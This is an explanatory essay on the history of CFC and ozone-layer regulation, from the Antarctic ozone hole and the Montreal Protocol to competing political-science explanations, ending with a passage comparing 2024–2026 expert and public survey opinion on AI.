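Diplomats had been negotiating since 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on non-essential sprays. The European Community preferred a cap on the capacity of CFC plants, which would have let its producers keep increasing output because they had spare capacity. Each side proposed a rule it already followed at home, so the other side would bear nearly all of the cost.

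They could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits. Andersen and colleagues record that 34 countries promised to cooperate on research, share information and adopt policies on activities that might alter the ozone layer. CFCs appeared only in an annex listing substances that might affect it. But the governments agreed to keep negotiating a protocol with controls.

### The hole over Antarctica

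In the Antarctic spring of 1981, Japanese, British and other research stations measured about 20 percent less ozone than usual. Andersen and colleagues report that none of the scientists published those results or checked with other stations. Readings from the ground and from the Nimbus 7 satellite were low again in 1982. Japanese scientists published the first report two years later but did not recognise its importance.

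Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their findings in Nature in May 1985. Springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped by about a third since the 1960s. The drop was several times the average loss that the IMOS task force had thought large enough to detect, though it lasted only a few weeks a year and covered one region.

Farman blamed CFCs in interviews and at news conferences. Andersen and colleagues think he went beyond the evidence, because nobody had yet shown the cause. No model of CFCs had predicted ozone loss like this. Some scientists suspected that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected that the sun had produced extra nitrogen oxides.

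The models had failed because of an assumption that went back to Molina and Rowland's first paper, that all the important chemistry took place between gases. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and three colleagues, including Rowland, proposed in 1986 that the missing reactions happened on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter:

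ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, the compound DuPont had cited in its defence in 1976, normally keep chlorine from reacting with ozone. On ice, the two react and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms in spring.

The original catalytic cycle also needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower polar stratosphere. Laboratory work, including Molina's, showed that chlorine could destroy ozone there without them:

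2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

Added together, these steps turn two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen and return both chlorine atoms.

Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 to look for the chlorine. The CFC producers' research programme, which eventually spent at least $20 million, helped pay for work on the hole. Andersen and colleagues say this money was valuable because it arrived quickly. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was most abundant. Solomon recalled, in an International Science Council article for the treaty's 35th anniversary, that governments were signing the Protocol while these flights were still going on. The scientists announced their results two weeks after the signing.

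Negotiators therefore had to base their scientific case on the global models and the measured build-up of CFCs in the air, rather than on proof that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the hole played little part in the talks because nobody could yet explain it. But the negotiators all knew about it. A sudden loss that no model had predicted was a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow, modest change, and it gave newspapers a picture to print. It may well have made governments more willing to accept limits, even if their delegates didn't cite it in the talks.

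The International Science Council's article wrongly says that scientists discovered in the mid-1970s that the ozone layer was thinning, which makes the early decisions look better supported than they were.

### DuPont's reversal and the argument in Washington

DuPont announced in 1986 that it would support an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions. Falkner writes that this destroyed the industry's united front against international restrictions. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

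Many observers suspected DuPont of trying to create a market it was well placed to win. It had worked on substitutes in the 1970s and revived that research in 1986. It had little hope of selling a substitute that cost several times as much as CFCs unless the law restricted CFCs. But the company had known this for years while opposing regulation, so the commercial motive does not explain the timing well. By 1986 the EPA was working to a court-approved timetable, the international assessment had found CFCs accumulating quickly, and something was destroying ozone over Antarctica. Some limit was becoming likely, and a worldwide one would suit DuPont better than an American one. The cap it supported would also have let the industry keep selling at least as much as it already did.

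The State Department and the EPA wanted much deeper cuts, and in late 1986 the American delegation began asking for CFCs to be almost eliminated eventually. Officials elsewhere in the administration, including the Interior Department and the White House science and budget offices, tried to reverse that position in the spring of 1987. Newspapers reported in May that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to a treaty. Hodel said the newspapers had misrepresented him, but the ridicule hurt his side.

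The president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of strong controls, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would greatly exceed the costs. In June the Senate, which had rejected a ban on spray cans alone in 1976, voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging a strong agreement. Reagan then approved a position close to the one the State Department and the EPA had asked for.

Public campaigning had resumed by this time. Andersen and colleagues record that in 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups called for an end to CFCs within ten years. That year schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging, and Greenpeace targeted chemical plants in West Germany and Luxembourg. These campaigns may have helped the officials who wanted a treaty, but the lawsuit, the scientific assessment and the negotiations had all begun earlier.

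### What the Protocol required

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and set limits as a share of each country's 1986 level.

| From | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% of 1986 |
| July 1993 | 80% of 1986 |
| July 1998 | 50% of 1986 |

The protocol also froze consumption of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay the cuts for ten years. Members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a company could not escape the rules by moving its factory to a non-member country and exporting from there.

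The limits applied to a weighted total for the whole group of compounds:

Consumption = sum of [weight × (production + imports − exports)]

The weight reflects how much ozone a kilogram of each compound destroys. It is 1 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. A country could therefore choose where to cut, and most would start with whatever was cheapest to replace. For the European Community that was spray cans, which still used a large share of its CFCs. The United States had already made those cuts and got no credit for them because the baseline was 1986, so the same 50 percent reduction was easier for countries that had waited.

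Halving CFC use would not have stopped the gases from building up. By 1987 industry had made about 19 times as much CFC-11 and CFC-12 as it produced in 1973, and most of that was still in the air or in equipment. The simple formula that reproduces the Academy's 1976 figures has a time constant of 72 years, which implies that about one seventy-second of the gas breaks down each year:

19 / 72 ≈ 0.26

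On this rough estimate, natural processes were removing only about a quarter as much CFC each year as was being produced, so emissions would have to fall by about three-quarters before concentrations levelled off.

Andersen and colleagues call the first controls "meagre". According to the International Science Council's description of a book by the political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor, the negotiators had only limited agreement about the danger. But they required experts to review the limits regularly, starting in 1990, and made it possible to tighten them. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a deliberate strategy of starting small and strengthening the rules later, and gives much of the credit to Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP. The treaty took effect on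 1 January 1989.

### The evidence of 1988

In early 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 pledge to stop production. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts.

Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Watson had assembled more than 100 scientists to recheck the satellite and ground records and correct them for instrument errors. They found that between 1969 and 1986 ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over a wide band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe, with larger losses in winter. They judged that CFCs had probably caused at least part of this loss. They also concluded that chlorine from human sources was the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

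On 24 March, less than three weeks after Heckert's letter, DuPont reversed its position and announced that it would stop producing CFCs. The speed of the reversal suggests that the panel's findings mattered a great deal. But by then there was also a treaty that would force DuPont's competitors to cut back, and the company was spending heavily on replacements. Falkner puts this spending at over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. DuPont's promise of 1975 had cost it nothing for thirteen years, and it acted on the promise only when it could expect to sell replacements.

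### Countries that moved early and late

The governments that restricted sprays early were also those that later pressed hardest for a treaty.

| Government | Restriction on CFC sprays |
|---|---|
| United States | Ban from 1978 |
| Sweden | Ban from 1979 |
| Canada | Ban on the main uses from 1980 |
| Norway | Ban from 1981 |
| European Community | 30% cut from 1976 levels by the end of 1981, and a cap on plant capacity |

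Europe's producers exported much of their output and had more to lose from a worldwide limit, and their governments faced less public pressure. Differences in science or technology do not explain the pattern. The science was the same everywhere, and Andersen and colleagues point out that European companies denied that alternatives were available even though the sprays they sold in the United States had contained no CFCs since the American ban.

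British consumers took up the issue about a decade after Americans did. The environmental group Friends of the Earth published lists of sprays without CFCs and prepared a boycott of the rest. In February 1988, shortly before the boycott was due to start, the eight largest British makers of toiletry sprays promised to stop using CFCs by the end of 1989. They had known about hydrocarbon propellants for years and their government had not ordered them to change, so the threat of losing customers seems to have been enough to persuade them.

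British companies, like American ones in 1975, abandoned CFC sprays before the law required it. But the British case doesn't isolate the effect of consumer pressure, because Britain had signed the Protocol by 1988 and manufacturers could expect restrictions anyway. The British public had also heard of the ozone hole by then, whereas the Americans who gave up CFC sprays in 1975 had only a theory to go on.

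The British government had resisted deep cuts during the negotiations, but in March 1989 it joined the rest of the Community in agreeing to end CFC use by the end of the century. Falkner finds that by the early 1990s Europe and the United States had nearly swapped positions. Most European governments wanted an early end to some of the transitional substitutes, while the United States, where DuPont and other firms had invested in them, was more cautious. The British company ICI had put more of its effort into substitutes without chlorine.

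### The ozone layer in 2026

The Antarctic ozone hole still opens every spring. At its worst in 2025, on 29 September, the missing ozone weighed 36.7 million tons (WMO 2026), compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. That made it the fourth or fifth weakest hole since 1992. The director of Europe's Copernicus monitoring service called the small hole a reassuring sign of steady progress (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025).

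The next one ranked seventh by average area in 48 years of monitoring, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), which attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold air over Antarctica. A single year is therefore poor evidence of recovery or failure. Paul Newman of the University of Maryland offers a more useful comparison in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The hole reached 10.5 million square miles, and he estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak level of 2000. The decline in those chemicals thus made this year's hole about 9 to 16 percent smaller.

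WMO's most recent projections, from the 2022 international assessment, are that ozone will return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

One of the treaty's exemptions may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because they expected only about 0.5 percent to escape and thought that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a Nature Communications study that found this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. Together, those figures imply emissions about 19 times as large as if 0.5 percent of the amount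 used in 2000 had escaped.

The study estimates that these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Even without the delay, recovery would come in about 2066, much later than the 2040 that WMO gives for most of the world. The researchers may be tracking the return of chlorine to its 1980 level, while WMO's dates are for ozone itself, which can recover sooner because rising carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

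## Competing explanations of why CFCs were restricted

Governments restricted CFCs twice, in American spray cans in 1978 and worldwide under a 1987 treaty. Both times they acted before scientists had shown that CFCs were depleting ozone. Political scientists have argued about the reasons ever since. Most of them tried to explain the treaty, and their conclusions do not always apply to the spray can ban.

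### Haas's network of experts

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. He begins with officials who face a problem too technical for them to understand. They cannot work out what their own country's interests are, so they turn to specialists. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and international policy, calls these specialists an epistemic community if they form a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and share four things:

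1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Beliefs about what causes the problem, which let them connect possible policies to likely results.
3. Tests of validity, meaning their own criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge in the field.
4. A common policy enterprise, in which they direct their expertise at a set of problems, presumably because they believe people will be better off.

Members can come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists. But chemists who agree only about chemistry do not qualify, because they might want different policies or none.

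Haas describes three stages by which such a network gains influence. First, uncertainty leads officials to ask for advice. The experts then interpret the data for them, explaining how the process works and what different actions would probably do. Finally, officials delegate work to the experts, some of whom gain positions in governments and international secretariats, where their views become part of the routine. A government they have persuaded can then influence others.

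Haas also accepts that this influence has limits, because domestic pressures and the distribution of power between countries constrain what governments do. He claims only that these constraints leave officials considerable freedom.

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) applies the theory to ozone. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers gathered information, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They used methods ranging from persuading individuals to what Haas calls the "capture" of decision-making channels. He thinks their influence on the United States and DuPont mattered most, because it changed the conditions under which every other government and company made its decisions.

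Haas's evidence includes documents from UNEP and the State Department and more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. One scientist at a nongovernmental organisation described the opponents of regulation as "Martians" with "a different standard of values", which supports the idea that members shared values as well as an understanding of the chemistry. But Haas held the interviews between 1988 and 1990, after the negotiations had succeeded, so participants may have given science and themselves too much credit.

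### Who belonged to it

UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas counted as members.

| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Rowland, Molina, Cicerone, McElroy, Wofsy, Crutzen, Farman |
| NASA | Stolarski, Watson |
| UNEP | Mostafa Tolba, Peter Usher |
| US government | Lee Thomas (EPA), John Negroponte and Richard Benedick (State Department) |

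The list also includes unnamed officials from two EPA offices. Five of the fourteen named members were officials at UNEP or in the American government. One of them, Benedick, negotiated the treaty for the United States. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told a Senate committee that Negroponte and Secretary of State George Shultz had given him that job.

This makes the theory hard to test. If the chief American negotiator belonged to the community, the community influenced the American position almost by definition. Haas can reply that moving into government is how experts and their allies gain power. But to show that the scientists made a difference, he needs evidence that these officials learned their views from the scientists, and that officials without such contacts behaved differently. He proposes such comparisons himself, over time and between countries.

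The list is also drawn from the 1980s. It leaves out Russell Train, who announced the spray ban for the EPA, and everyone from the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It also includes no one from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which petitioned for the ban and later sued to revive regulation.

By 1976 the scientists had formed a network, but it met only part of Haas's definition. Most specialists accepted that CFCs would destroy ozone, and they largely agreed on how to test the theory. But they lacked the fourth element, a common policy, since some wanted an immediate ban and the Academy's committee wanted to wait.

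### Consensus or campaign

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann makes a similar objection in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002). He says that, strictly speaking, no epistemic community existed before the joint international assessments of the 1980s. Before then, a few scientists, above all Rowland, combined their findings with political demands. Many of Rowland's colleagues considered him an extremist. Grundmann argues that the public concern these advocates and their allies aroused did more to bring about controls than agreement among specialists did.

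James Lovelock, who first detected CFCs in the air over Ireland, had opposed regulating them. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* quotes him as saying in 1995 that if Rowland had not been so "missionary", the public and politicians would probably never have taken the issue seriously. Lovelock disliked this way of doing science, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Rowland. But people who lose an argument may overrate the campaign that beat them, and he was recalling events from twenty years earlier.

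The treaty negotiations provide better evidence of public pressure. Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired them, recalled that the American delegation used the media to raise public expectations and so push the European Community towards deeper cuts. American environmentalists also went to Britain, where their work led to television interviews and questions in Parliament. In April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them, which suggests that it could not ignore their campaign. But Lang left open whether outside pressure or Europe's own rethinking had changed the Community's position.

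Grundmann's figures are weaker evidence than his anecdotes. He measures public attention by press coverage, and found eight articles in the New York Times in the weeks before the signing but only two reports in the German press. Ten articles are too few to show much, and newspapers also cover a subject because governments are already acting on it, so government action could have prompted the coverage.

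Peter Morrisette argued in 1989 that the public's perception of the danger had helped produce the treaty, along with better science and acceptable substitutes. He pointed to people's fear of skin cancer and to the impression of global catastrophe that the ozone hole created.

Haas and Grundmann disagree less than they seem to about who mattered, since both accounts include Rowland, Molina and Crutzen. They differ on whom the scientists had to persuade. Haas emphasises officials and companies, while Grundmann thinks the scientists succeeded by winning credibility with the public. In the 1970s Rowland was trying to persuade all of these groups, so his career can support either theory.

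### How science reached the officials

Other scholars examine how the science was presented to the people who used it. Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", people who translate research into terms that officials can act on. Brokers choose which findings to present and how to frame them, and their framing can favour one policy over another. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book, describes knowledge and power in her account as influencing each other.

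According to Grundmann, Cicerone told Congress that an error of a factor of two could make the ozone problem half or twice as large. Industry described the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. Until 1985 people spoke of the ozone layer "thinning". Rowland then began to call the loss over Antarctica a "hole", which sounds more like sudden damage than gradual wear.

Projections could also frame the issue, because an official's idea of the danger would depend on which one they saw. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* notes that modellers projected 90 percent more damage to health when they assumed CFC emissions would grow by 2.5 percent a year than when they assumed 1.2 percent. Both growth rates were plausible in the mid-1980s.

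Litfin's theory is easier to apply after the event than before it, because one can always say that the winning side had the stronger frame. It is more convincing when somebody proposed the frame before the outcome was known, as the IMOS task force did when it put the burden of proof on opponents of regulation, sixteen months before the agencies announced the ban.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Parson (2003) gives more weight to formal assessments, in which a recognised body reviews the research and states what the evidence supports. On this view, separate papers rarely settle a political argument because each side can cite the ones it likes. An authoritative assessment gives negotiators a common starting point and makes the science harder to dispute.

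Robert Watson of NASA had the same idea. He told Grundmann that in the early 1980s there were six reports on the state of ozone science, from the European Community, NASA, the Academy, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and the British government. Industry focused on the differences between them, so he worked to replace them with a single international report, which appeared in 1986.

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, objects that the Ozone Trends Panel's assessment, possibly the most important one, came out in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. The objection is fair for the signing, although negotiators did have the 1986 report. It does not apply to what happened next, since DuPont stopped defending CFCs nine days after the panel reported.

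### Law, costs and commercial interests

The explanations above don't account for why the American government had to respond to the science. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) gives Congress much of the credit for this. In 1975 the House passed an early version of the provision requiring the EPA to regulate threats to the ozone layer. The final version became law in August 1977 as part of the Clean Air Act amendments. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* attributes the wording largely to Radford Byerly, who worked for the House Science Committee.

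The wording mattered because it settled in advance what officials should do about a danger that scientists had not proved. In 1981 Representative Thomas Luken and Senator Lloyd Bentsen tried to remove the EPA's duty to regulate and leave it only a research role. Senator Robert Stafford led the successful opposition, so the duty remained, but the EPA acted on it only because NRDC sued in 1984.

Pielke and Betsill correctly trace the spray ban to the Toxic Substances Control Act and the food and drug law. Grundmann attributes it to the Clean Air Act, but the amendments to that act cannot explain the ban, because the agencies announced their decision ten months before the amendments passed.

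Other explanations are based on what each country stood to gain or lose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, comparing the ozone and climate treaties in 2007, argued that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because Americans alone would gain far more than the controls would cost them. The president's Council of Economic Advisers had reached much the same conclusion before the signing. In 1994, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued more generally that a country would push for controls if it was ecologically vulnerable and could cut emissions cheaply, and would resist them if it was less vulnerable and cuts were expensive.

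Haas has a strong reply to these theories, which is that governments could not see the ozone layer thinning and so depended on experts to tell them how vulnerable they were. The 1987 cost-benefit analysis needed scientists' forecast of ozone loss and their estimate of the resulting cancers. But British and French officials could read the same forecasts and still wanted weaker limits, so differences in cost must have mattered too.

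Companies knew more than governments about costs. Falkner calls this advantage "technological power." Governments looked to the chemical industry for substitutes and never seriously considered developing their own. In 1988 observers did not expect producers to make HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would begin by the end of 1990. A government that had set its deadlines by the earlier forecast would have given industry over two years more than it needed.

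Falkner mainly covers 1988 to 1995, and his argument is strongest on how quickly governments tightened the treaty. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* extends his argument to the period before 1987, saying that progress on alternatives had already made policies easier to adopt. This is plainly true for sprays. But substitutes alone do not explain the timing, because butane was cheaper than CFCs before 1974 and CFC production was still growing.

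### Six facts to explain

The table compares the explanations with six events from the history. "Not covered" means an explanation gives no clear reason to expect either outcome. Several of the explanations are about relations between countries, so leaving out American shoppers is not a failure.

| Explanation | Fall in use, 1974–77 | Senate rejects ban, 1976 | Agencies act before the Academy advised | Stall after 1979 | Europe's reluctance | Treaty of 1987 |
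|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas: expert network | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Fails | Partly | Fits |
| Litfin: framing by brokers | Not covered | Not covered | Fits | Partly | Fits | Fits |
| Parson: formal assessments | Not covered | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fits | Fits |
| Grundmann: advocates and media | Fits | Fails | Partly | Fits | Fits | Partly |
| Morrisette: public perception | Fits | Fails | Partly | Fits | Partly | Fits |
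| Pielke and Betsill: legislation | Not covered | Fits | Partly | Partly | Not covered | Fits |
| Sunstein: American costs and benefits | Not covered | Fails | Fits | Partly | Not covered | Fits |
| Sprinz and Vaahtoranta: national interests | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| Falkner: business and technology | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fits | Partly | Partly |

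Almost every theory accounts for the treaty, which is unsurprising because the theorists already knew how the negotiations had ended. The other columns are more useful for telling the theories apart.

The fall in CFC use is the hardest event for the theories about experts and officials to explain, because sales began to drop before any assessment had appeared or any agency had imposed restrictions. Haas could correctly say that shoppers were responding to scientists, but they heard from the scientists through newspapers and television. This fits Grundmann's explanation that scientists promoted giving up CFC sprays, the press spread the idea and consumers followed. Falkner's theory adds that the change was easy because substitutes were already in the stores.

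The Senate vote of August 1976 is hard to explain if politicians were giving in to the public. Morrisette and Grundmann could answer that shoppers had already dealt with much of the problem, so there was less reason to demand a law. The vote fits Parson's theory better, because the Academy's assessment was less than six weeks away. Pielke and Betsill record that the Senate passed its own version of the duty to regulate around that time. Senators may have been willing to make the EPA act on the evidence but unwilling to decide the matter themselves.

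Two months later the agencies announced a ban, sooner than the Academy's committee had advised. Parson's theory explains why they waited for the report but not why they then disregarded its advice on timing. The timing also counts against Haas's theory, because the committee came as close as any body then did to speaking officially for the experts, and it wanted more research first. Haas's defenders can say that officials had accepted the community's view of the causes, but the agencies' own reasoning was closer to a comparison of costs and benefits.

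The stall after 1979 is the strongest evidence against Haas. The Academy's forecast of ozone loss was then at its highest, and most of the scientists on his list were already studying the problem. If expert agreement on a serious danger were enough, the EPA would have regulated refrigerants and foam around 1980. Haas could answer that the experts' allies lost influence when Ronald Reagan took office, which is consistent with his third stage. But then the influence of experts would depend on who wins elections, and the EPA had missed its own deadline before Reagan was elected. The cost of replacing CFCs in refrigerators and the lack of public interest explain the delay more directly.

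Europe's reluctance is better support for Haas's theory, which predicts that governments will act later where the expert network has less access to power. None of the officials on his list worked for a European government. But Sprinz and Vaahtoranta can attribute the same difference to European producers' large exports. Both explanations may be right, because a government that wants to protect its exporters has a reason to limit the influence of inconvenient experts.

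A note in Haas's own article suggests that procedure also mattered. The European Community first worked out its positions in a committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers, who each served for six months. Once Britain had left this committee, it could support stricter controls. Britain could still block a decision in the full council, but it now had to argue against stricter proposals. None of the theories in the table would have predicted this change.

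The best explanation of the spray ban combines several of the theories. Scientists supplied the reason to act, and Rowland's campaign made it widely known. Cheap substitutes let shoppers and companies respond quickly, and existing laws let officials follow with a ban. The 1987 treaty depended much more on officials, assessments and the interests of producers, so Haas's theory explains it much better than it explains the 1978 ban.

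### Three different claims

Many short accounts of the CFC case combine three claims that need different evidence.

The first explanation is that scientists identified the problem. This is true, and it is consistent with all the rival explanations. CFCs have no smell and the predicted harm was decades away, so no consumer or regulator would have noticed the problem unaided. Even specialists could miss it, as Lovelock did when he found the gases in the air and assumed they were harmless.

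The second claim is that scientists chose the policy. Molina and Rowland proposed a ban on sprays, and regulators adopted something very similar. But other scientists gave different advice, and officials decided whose advice to follow. The treaty's 50 percent cut was a compromise between governments rather than a scientific result, and it was too small to stop CFCs from building up. In February 1987, Lang thought a cut of no more than 10 to 20 percent was feasible over the next decade. The science had not changed enough by September to explain the larger cut.

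Scientists could not avoid policy altogether, though. Grundmann cites the physicist Harvey Brooks, who observed that the scientists in the CFC dispute kept having to make value judgements, however hard they tried to stick to the facts. Someone had to decide who bore the burden of proof and how much evidence was enough. Rowland took a reasonable position that did not follow from the chemistry when he told a congressional subcommittee that economic disruption should carry minimal weight compared with possible harm to the environment.

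The history does not establish the third claim, that public pressure was unnecessary, and Haas does not assert it. He argues that experts can guide officials within limits set partly by domestic politics. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) is also more careful than many retellings. It says that policymakers "listened to science", but also credits citizens and corporate leaders with complementary action.

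Manufacturers felt pressure from consumers before politicians felt it from voters, because a company notices falling sales even if nobody writes to a senator. Part of the confusion about why CFCs were restricted comes from counting only the pressure from voters.

### The same science without the shoppers

If Americans had gone on buying CFC sprays as before, despite Molina and Rowland's paper and the Academy's conclusions, propellant emissions in 1977 would have been at least 511 million pounds, the 1973 figure, instead of about 300 million, and the ban would have had to remove 1.7 times as much gas.

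If industry's costs rose in proportion, the EPA's estimate of $169 million to $267 million a year would become roughly $290 million to $450 million. But the ban would also eventually prevent about 12,000 skin cancers a year in the United States instead of about 7,000. The economic case would therefore be about as strong, and an agency that looked only at costs and benefits should have reached the same decision.

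Restricting CFCs would have been politically harder. Companies would still have been selling perhaps two billion CFC sprays a year, and could have cited those sales as proof that the sprays offered more than a "negligible benefit". Fewer brands would have reformulated early. Johnson Wax might have seen no advantage in advertising that its cans contained no CFCs, and DuPont would have had more support from its customers.

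But officials had started work before they could have known that sales would fall, so the agencies would probably have proposed a ban even if sales had not fallen.

Real cases come close to this imaginary one, but none isolates the effect of consumers, because weak consumer pressure coincided with other obstacles to regulation. In the European Community, people went on buying aerosols and governments settled for weaker limits, but the Community's producers also exported more. In the United States, regulation of CFCs in refrigerants and foam stalled. Shoppers could hardly avoid those products, but the CFCs in them were also more expensive to replace.

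Shoppers had little direct effect on the ozone layer. If CFC use in sprays was about a third below its 1973 level in 1975 and two-fifths below it by 1977, Americans avoided releasing roughly 570 million pounds over those three years, or about four months of world production at the 1973 rate. Under the illustrative formula based on the Academy's figures, that reduction would have prevented a temporary ozone loss of about 0.03 percent.

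If the boycott mattered, it was mainly because it weakened opposition to a permanent ban. Without it, the agencies would probably still have banned most CFC sprays, but later or with more exemptions. A delay past January 1981 would have left the decision to an EPA administrator who doubted the ozone theory. Regulation could then have taken years, as it did for refrigerants and foam, where nearly nine years passed between the EPA's notice of a possible production cap and the first treaty limits.

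## Expert concern, public concern and consumer behaviour on AI, 2025–2026

In 1975, Americans who had heard the ozone theory began to avoid buying CFC sprays, well before any federal label or ban. Most Americans in 2026 say that artificial intelligence is bad for society, but they have not given it up in the same way. The most visible boycott of a chatbot seems to have led many of its users to switch to a competing one.

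In surveys, the public is more negative about AI in general than experts are, but experts think a major disaster is more likely. Majorities of both groups worry that the government will regulate AI too little. People who treat the CFC case as a precedent for AI tend to picture alarmed experts and a calm public, which these findings do not support.

### The same questions to experts and the public

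*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Pew recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses and found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
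| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The experts' optimism may come partly from knowledge and partly from self-interest, since 76 percent of them expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24 percent of the public. They were also not specialists in catastrophic risk. For example, someone who had presented a better way to read mammograms would have qualified as an expert. Pew did not include catastrophe among the specific worries it compared.

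A smaller survey from 2025 found more pessimism in both groups. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Among the public, 83 percent said AI's present effect on society was negative, and 77 percent expected its future effect to be negative. Among the practitioners, the figures were 46 percent and 51 percent. But they recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30 percent of their "public" worked in technology, so the percentages do not represent any wider population.

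The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of its experts and 42.0 percent of its public panel expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The figure for experts is almost the same as Pew's, but the figure for the public is 25 points higher than Pew's. Pew's measure of public concern barely moved between 2024 and 2026, so Americans had probably not become that much more hopeful. People who agree to take repeated forecasting surveys may be more interested in AI than most, and the two surveys may have offered different answer choices.

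In its next survey, in May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. These answers are compatible with the experts' general optimism, because someone can expect a technology such as aviation to do more good than harm and still expect it to cause a disaster of that size.

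### What Americans want done

General concern about AI has grown since 2021, but most of the increase came by August 2024. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, 15 points more than in 2021 but only one point more than in August 2024. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) describes a faster change in a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults. In March 2026, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025.

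Fewer Americans fear catastrophe from AI than fear ordinary harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results of an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In the poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to the hacking of secure computers, 65 percent to the loss of many jobs, 54 percent to greater inequality and 33 percent to human extinction. It is unclear whether this last third is more pessimistic than the experts, because the poll did not ask for probabilities, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might reasonably call that a high risk.

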